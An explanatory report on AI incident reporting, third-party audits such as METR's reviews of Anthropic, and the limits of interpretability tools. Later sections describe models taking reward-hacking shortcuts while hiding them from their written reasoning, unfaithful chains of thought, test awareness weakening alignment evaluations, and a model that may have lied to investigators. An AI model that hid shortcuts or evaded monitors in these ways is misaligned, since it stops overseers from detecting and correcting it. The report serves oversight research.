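Public databases can also be used to track whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as harm, and anyone can submit a case. The OECD runs a monitor that scans the news for AI incidents and for hazards, meaning potential dangers. Both help researchers find cases that no law requires anyone to publish. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over harms that are slow and spread out. A hiring tool that shortlists one group slightly less often than another would probably never appear in one.

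The larger difficulty, they explain, is that a count of incidents mixes together three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that somebody records

Suppose the number of recorded incidents rises from 100 to 300 in a year. If people used AI twice as much and journalists covered 1.5 times as large a share of the harms, these two changes would explain the whole increase (2 × 1.5 = 3), and each use would be as safe as before.

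Incident reports also lack a consistent unit, since one entry can describe many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of what a few sources chose to publish.

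They propose asking a narrow question and estimating use and harm separately. For the hiring tool, the question could be how many qualified applicants it scored and wrongly rejected each year. If both the number of applicants and the share wrongly rejected are rising, the problem is escalating. If more people apply but the share falls, the company's corrections may be working. If nobody can estimate one of the two numbers, the trend is unknown.

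The new laws won't supply the missing numbers by themselves. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, that nobody is required to combine or publish them, and that SB 53 requires no public disclosure. FRONTIER would give Congress anonymised yearly totals from 2028, but its reporting section doesn't require figures on how much people used each model.

### Lessons from aircraft, medical devices and cars

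*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours collecting reports of harm from AI in use, and suggests that existing regulators could act on some of these reports without new powers. Other industries have used incident reporting systems for decades.

American aviation is the best model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to describe their own mistakes, and analysts receive detailed accounts of events that caused no damage. A separate agency, the National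 Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can compel people to give evidence.

Pilots' voluntary incident reports show how things go wrong, but not how often. If twice as many pilots report landing on the wrong runway, the mistake may have become more common, or pilots may trust the reporting system more. Counting flights wouldn't show which, because nobody knows what share of near misses pilots report.

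AI has nothing similar. In Europe, laboratories report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission can fine them. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this is weaker than a promise not to punish honest mistakes. A full amnesty would go too far, since a laboratory could then escape penalties for serious negligence by reporting it. A more sensible system would let employees report near misses to a separate body with no power to fine, and keep penalties for actual harm and for concealment.

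Medical devices are more like AI products, and some contain AI. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they recurred, so the duty includes some near misses. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, where a hospital can check whether others have had the same problem with a device.

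Incident reporting works better for a pump that stops than for software that makes a wrong judgement. If an AI tool overlooks a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and by the time anyone finds it, they may not think to blame the software. The FDA's database of reports also lacks figures on how much hospitals use each device. Suppose one scanning tool has 40 reports and another has ten. If the first has read 4 million scans and the second 100,000, the second has ten times as many reports per scan. The FDA warns that the reports can't establish how often a problem occurs.

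Crash reporting for automated cars has a simpler trigger. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies don't have to decide whether the software was at fault, so they have less room to argue that a crash doesn't count. Lawmakers could take the same approach to AI by requiring a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment or somebody copies a model's weights without permission, and assessing catastrophic risk later.

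The crash reports don't allow a fair comparison between companies. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, and only some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically. If two manufacturers each have 100 crashes, and one learns of 90 while the other learns of 30, the one with better monitoring will appear three times as dangerous. A regulator that ranked AI laboratories by the number of incidents they reported would make the same mistake, and would give the laboratories a reason to monitor less carefully.

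## How does monitoring compare with audits?

In an audit, an outsider checks a company's claims about its AI against the evidence. The auditor may look at the system for only a few weeks, whereas monitoring covers more of the system's life. But in monitoring, the company usually chooses what to measure and reads the results itself, and it has more reason than an auditor to overlook a bad figure.

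Suppose the software company reports that its hiring tool agreed with the experts on 90% of its quarterly sample of CVs. An auditor asks for all 300 CVs and finds that the company left out 30 that the tool couldn't read. The tool agreed with the experts on 243 of the other 270, which is 90%. If the unreadable CVs count as failures, agreement is 81%, below the 85% alarm threshold. Without the auditor, the company could have repeated this mistake every quarter.

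A real audit found a similar error. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and also criticised the survey's size and framing. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

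### How an audit goes stale

An audit can become outdated as soon as the model changes. If an auditor approves a hiring tool in January and the laboratory replaces the underlying model in March, the January report is little help to an applicant the tool rejects in November. If the laboratory replaced the model every three months, a yearly audit would cover one version in four.

Audits of the leading laboratories also lag behind the newest models. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July, more than three months earlier. By then METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

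More frequent audits would help, but a full audit after every small update would be very expensive. A more sensible rule would require the auditor to repeat only the checks that a change could affect. Monitoring can help decide when to repeat them. For example, a sudden drop in the hiring tool's agreement with experts suggests that the last audit no longer describes the tool accurately. Audits, in turn, give people a reason to believe the monitoring figures.

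### What different levels of access allow

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that most audits of leading models consisted only of sending inputs and reading the outputs. They argued that auditors should also get "white-box" access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and deployed it.

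Access to the internals makes it easier to find failures. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which hidden sentence might raise a CV's score. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for a sentence that works. They can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that it normally doesn't show. Documents from the company's own tests show the auditor what went wrong there, so they can look at those problems first.

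*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries let the auditor test the actual system instead of relying on documents about it, and try situations that haven't come up yet. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum may not be enough. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

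For the hiring tool, the levels of access might look like this. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input.

| Access | What the auditor could do | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | Whether the name alone changes the score on those CVs | Whether the bank's real shortlists are fair |
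| Internal documents | Compare internal test results with public claims | Whether the company has left out bad results it knew about | Whether the tests were any good |
| Logs | Recalculate shortlisting rates from past decisions | How the tool treated real applicants | Anything the company didn't record |
| Weights and activations | Search systematically for inputs that fool the model | How well the model resists a strong attack | How the bank uses the scores |
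| Staff interviews | Ask engineers which checks they skip when they are busy | Whether people follow the written procedures | What staff don't know or won't admit |

The levels work best together. Logs might show that the tool shortlists far fewer women, and queries could then test whether career gaps explain the difference. An interview might reveal that an engineer had noticed the problem a year earlier.

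Since 2024, METR has worked with several of these levels of access. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it had query access for ten business days and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also saw internal models and their raw reasoning.

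In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The companies that take part in such arrangements seem to have largely accepted Casper and colleagues' argument that queries are not enough. But the arrangements are voluntary, and the companies set many of the terms.

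In an earlier review of Anthropic's work, METR (2026) worried that models' awareness of being tested weakens the results of alignment tests. Giving auditors more company documents doesn't fix this problem if they rely on such tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that if a model does misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered.

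*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of this argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reason is less comforting than Anthropic's because it will stop applying if the models keep improving and nothing else changes.

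They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is only slightly reassuring if the methods would often miss a high risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, that verdict should reduce the outsider's estimate only to about 7%. If the methods missed just 10% of high-risk cases, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

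METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld and the public still hasn't seen. These examples led its reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the strongest argument for outside audits in this episode, because even a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

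The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and didn't check its claims against logs or run their own tests. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions the same. But Anthropic could have blocked a harsher review, and readers might not have known it existed.

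METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether the redactions mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence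 it could and couldn't discuss.

This is a reasonable compromise if the information would help competitors, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement. METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. A second auditor with the same access could help a good deal, because readers could at least see whether two independent groups reached the same conclusion.

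### What happened when lawmakers required audits

New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 12% of men and 9% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool.

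In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some don't use such tools and others can decide that theirs fall outside it. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output largely determines the decision or outweighs every other factor. An employer could therefore say that its recruiters only take the score into account, and an outsider could not easily check. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that employers with bad results tended not to publish them.

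The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had received two complaints about these tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone whether it needed an audit. The law might have worked much better if employers had to register their tools with the city.

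The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission publishes a list of these services, so they can't decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them. The first round of audit reports came out in late 2024, and several contained negative findings. This is a far better record than New York's, although supervising a couple of dozen very large platforms is easier than supervising thousands of employers.

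The audits have been slow and sometimes deferential. The first platforms had to comply from late August 2023 but published their audits around the end of November 2024, so the public might have waited 14 months to read about a failure in September 2023. The Act's duties are vague, and some auditors judged companies by definitions the companies had supplied. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened before any of these audits were finished.

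American banks have the longest experience with continuous checking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models that banks use for decisions such as lending. They asked banks to validate a model before use, monitor it afterwards and compare its predictions with what happened. The people doing these checks were supposed to be independent of the model's builders and to have enough influence to get the model changed. Government examiners could then check the bank's work.

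This design is good because the checking continues between the examiners' visits, but it depends on the bank giving its reviewers enough time and authority. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model for a trading portfolio with little testing. The bank's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet in the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look much less risky. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The loss had other causes too, but a competent reviewer with a few more days could well have caught the error.

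In April 2026, the banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version that keeps the main ideas but excludes generative AI and AI agents. If an American bank used a language model to score applicants, the country's best-tested system of model oversight would therefore not cover that model, though the bank could choose to apply the same methods.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. It also reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

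The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

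AI laws could copy much of this. A regulator could collect fees from laboratories, choose the auditors and recheck some of their work. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, because no instrument measures the risk from a model the way a sensor measures smoke.

METR accepts free use of the laboratories' models for its evaluations, but not cash. Its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that this model had lied to them (TNW, 2026). They could have reduced the risk by running the same analysis with another company's model and comparing the answers.

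In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

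These are serious objections, especially to treating METR as a substitute for a regulator. But they weaken METR's reassurances more than its criticisms. A reviewer with friends at Anthropic might agree too quickly that the risk is low, but would have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of the company's monitoring. If anything, the ties make the critical parts of the October review more believable.

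### Too few people to do the work

Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees. If it placed six people at each of five leading laboratories, as it has at Anthropic, it would have only about five left to run the organisation and do other research. Assigning auditors at random would also achieve little if only two or three groups were qualified.

People with the right skills move between the laboratories, research groups and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, discloses that since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has gone to the state office that receives incident reports. These moves show how hard it would be to find experts who have never worked for a laboratory and never will, though they don't make the report wrong. It may be more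 realistic to bar people from auditing a laboratory for a year or two after leaving it, and from joining one for a year or two after auditing it.

States have started to decide who may audit AI systems. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law on how verification organisations can assess AI and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. The state has until January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations. Illinois had gone further in July by enacting the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers (MLex, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states.

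Europe relies partly on experts whom the companies don't choose, which avoids the problem of a company picking a friendly auditor. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 members, according to TNW, and can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert lets the Commission use its powers to investigate. However, the panel's part-time advisers can't monitor a laboratory day to day.

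A licence doesn't guarantee that an auditor has a sound method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could therefore confirm every score without learning whether the model was safe.

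This is a good argument against treating an audit certificate as proof that a model is safe, but not against audits in general. Ziosi and colleagues defend an approach in which the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then verifies their claims, and they conclude that California needs a stronger network of evaluators to make it work. Many of the claims worth verifying are simple. An auditor doesn't need a science of AI alignment to check what share of its traffic a laboratory monitors, whether the software company dropped 30 CVs from its sample, or whether a filter is switched on. With a single test message, an auditor would have found that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms.

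## Why can nobody fully explain a large model, even with complete access?

A full explanation of a model would be one that a person could follow and use to predict correctly what the model would do with any input. Nobody has produced one for a large language model, even with access to all of its weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the problem, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers design the training procedure but don't specify what a model learns from it.

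### Readable weights

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by weights, combines the results and passes new lists, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. If the hiring tool prompts the model to rate a CV from 1 to 100, the rating is the number the model outputs.

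The model's calculations are ordinary arithmetic, but a single weight means very little by itself. Suppose a neuron in the model computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if a CV mentions banking and b is 1 if it mentions managing people. The neuron outputs 1 only if the CV mentions both, so the weight on banking makes no difference for an applicant whose CV doesn't mention managing people. If the CV mentions both, the effect depends on the next layer, which may raise the score, lower it, or cancel this neuron's output against another's.

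Someone who had memorised a model's trillion weights could still only repeat the arithmetic to the applicant who came forty-first, not explain the result. Reading speed isn't the obstacle, because a computer can read all the weights in minutes, though a person reading one a second would need about 31,700 years.

Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated, which makes it harder to explain a model by examining one neuron at a time. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one likely cause is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A model can do this by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

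A large model has room for many such patterns. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. With 10,000 neurons the overlap is about 0.01, so far more than 10,000 concepts can fit with little interference, as long as only a few are active at once. But these concepts share neurons, so an engineer who switched off a neuron that responds to career gaps might also damage the model's handling of dates or Portuguese. Some patterns may not match any concept that people have a word for.

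### Testing every input

Another approach is to ignore the inside of the model and test what it does, but no one can test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that tried a trillion prompts a second would need 10^88 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish helps only with short texts. If ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^20 sensible prompts of 20 tokens, and the same computer could run them all in about three years. A CV of 1,000 tokens would still have 10^1,000 sensible versions.

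So testers can only try a sample of inputs, and a sample of ordinary CVs probably won't contain the sentence somebody hides in a CV next month. Barez and colleagues also note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people make the stronger claim that mathematics forbids a full explanation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never gives a discriminatory score" could be one.

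But Rice's theorem covers all possible programs, including ones with unlimited memory and running time, and it doesn't rule out analysing a particular program. A model that reads at most 100,000 tokens and produces one score does a finite amount of arithmetic and stops, so in principle someone could run it on every input and record the results. An AI agent that runs indefinitely and keeps notes in external files is closer to the programs in the theorem, although real computers have limited memory too.

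The practical barrier is the amount of computation required. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so with every known method the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They still verified some properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, but those networks had 300 neurons each, while a large language model has millions.

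A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. An engineer can write a rule about a distant aircraft in terms of distance, angle and speed, but nobody has a formula for a fair ranking of CVs.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Interpretability researchers try to find simpler structure in the numbers. Probes are the easiest of their tools to use. Suppose the software company wants to know whether its model picks up an applicant's sex from CVs that don't state it. Its engineers take 10,000 of these CVs from people whose sex they know, run them through the model, and save the activations from one layer. They train a small classifier, the probe, to guess the applicant's sex from these activations, and test it on new CVs. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information about the applicant's sex.

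The probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The model might register that an applicant captained a women's hockey team without this affecting the score. To find out, the engineers would have to remove the information from the activations and see whether the score changed. They can also only probe for information they have thought to look for.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that they didn't choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a mixture of a few entries from a very large dictionary, which it learns during training. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the version rebuilt from the dictionary, a typical version of the training minimises

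‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of the amounts of all entries used)

The first term keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original. The second term pushes most of the amounts to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call each entry a feature. They read the texts that activate it most strongly, then give it a label such as "gap in employment".

These labels are guesses, and whatever the features don't reconstruct stays unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that many features may be illusory or have no causal role. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. This is awkward for regulators, because two honest auditors could examine the same model and produce different lists of concepts.

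Attribution graphs link features into a path from the input to the output. Lindsey and colleagues used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stood in for the original's neurons, and for each prompt they added "error nodes" to account for the differences between the two models. They then traced how strongly the features affected one another and the next token, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

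One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this path in the original model, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate step about Texas affected the answer, though the researchers also found a more direct path to "Austin".

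Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The error nodes have no interpretation, and the graphs don't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between parts of the text. If the same success rate held for the hiring tool and 40 rejected applicants asked for reasons, engineers could give about ten of them a partial explanation.

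The replacement model might also reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers found no mechanism for deception in the replacement, they couldn't conclude that the original had none.

Some of these limits may ease. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate the labelling, which otherwise takes a lot of human work. But most current methods explain a single output token, and a chatbot's answer may have hundreds. Finding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it, because other parts of the model can take over when engineers disable it. Barez and colleagues, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), call reliable control an open challenge.

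### Descriptions in plain English

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English instead of using the dictionary (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The descriptions eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% would be no better than always guessing the average.

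The tool has helped find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

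But the descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description included a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives one reason for the false claims: the training checks only whether a description contains enough to rebuild the activation, so it doesn't penalise false additions that leave the rebuilt activation unchanged.

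In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase of training in which another AI model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this method throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The tool takes too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript, which limits its use for routine monitoring.

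It isn't clear how much such tools add to reading what a model wrote. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

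This negative result is fairly credible because all four researchers had helped to develop one of the tools they tested. But the same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests where researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide something. They may work better for finding a strange habit than for explaining an ordinary decision, such as how a model ranked an applicant.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to explain the weights themselves. They split a model's weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. They understood some of these parts well enough to edit the model by hand and change how it predicts emotions. Their model had four layers and 67 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be about 15,000 times larger. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most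 detailed analyses of this kind have involved small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

Barez and colleagues regard the weaknesses of current methods as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That seems right for explanations of particular behaviours. But even a perfect account of a whole model would probably be far too long for anyone to read, because a model that can answer questions on a million topics has to store something about each.

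### Can a model's written reasoning be trusted?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, and monitors often rely on it. But a model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence most of the time.

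Those models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A long cyberattack is harder to plan without notes, so the written reasoning may be more informative there. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research suggesting that the reliability of written reasoning depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

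Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

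| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61% improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were about 46 unmentioned shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start.

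This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other runs. But in a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Other kinds of training pressure may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers penalised open models for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. But models trained without the penalty showed more signs of broader misbehaviour, so developers can't simply drop such penalties.

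If lawmakers fined companies for alarming passages in a model's reasoning, companies would have a reason to train the model not to produce them, and monitors that read the reasoning would catch less. Publishing all of the reasoning could create similar pressure, since companies would want it to look good. It would be better to let auditors read the reasoning in confidence and to require companies to disclose whether they rewarded or penalised it during training.

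### Partial explanations and simpler models

Researchers can answer a specific question about a model without fully explaining it. Karvonen and colleagues asked why the model Gemma misread a short piece of code. The code defined a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the misreading. An AI agent ran the investigation, and a complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

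The software company could do the same for the applicant who came forty-first. It could remove only the two-year career gap from her CV and run the tool 30 times. If she moved up to eighteenth place on average, she would know that the gap had hurt her, and she might have grounds for a complaint. These tests have limits, because details can matter in combination. Testing 20 details of a CV separately takes 20 edits, but testing every combination takes more than a million.

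Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people shouldn't use models that need such investigation for important decisions. A simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong for some inputs, since otherwise it could replace the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten. Rudin recommends using models simple enough for people to understand directly, and argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful categories. For example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as a widely used commercial tool.

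A simple hiring tool could give two points for each year of relevant experience, up to ten years, and ten points for a required licence. An applicant with four years and a licence would have 18 points. If she came forty-first, just behind someone with 20, she would know exactly why, and that another year of experience would have brought her level. A simple model can still be unfair, as points for experience may put mothers who took time off at a disadvantage, but everyone can see the rule and argue about it.

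The main objection is that CVs are free text rather than neat categories. A sensible compromise would be to use a language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience. The applicant could check these before a simple formula scored them. Barez and colleagues describe a similar design, the concept bottleneck model, which makes its predictions from a fixed list of concepts. It becomes less accurate if the list leaves out something important. Newer versions also use information from outside the list, which restores accuracy but makes the model less transparent.

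For ranking job applicants, a simple formula seems the better default, and a company that wants to use a more complex model should have to show that the model picks better people. Simple formulas can't replace general chatbots or coding agents, because nobody knows how to reduce what those systems do to a short list of rules. Some researchers train language models with far fewer active connections to make their workings easier to follow, but most systems in use today aren't built this way.

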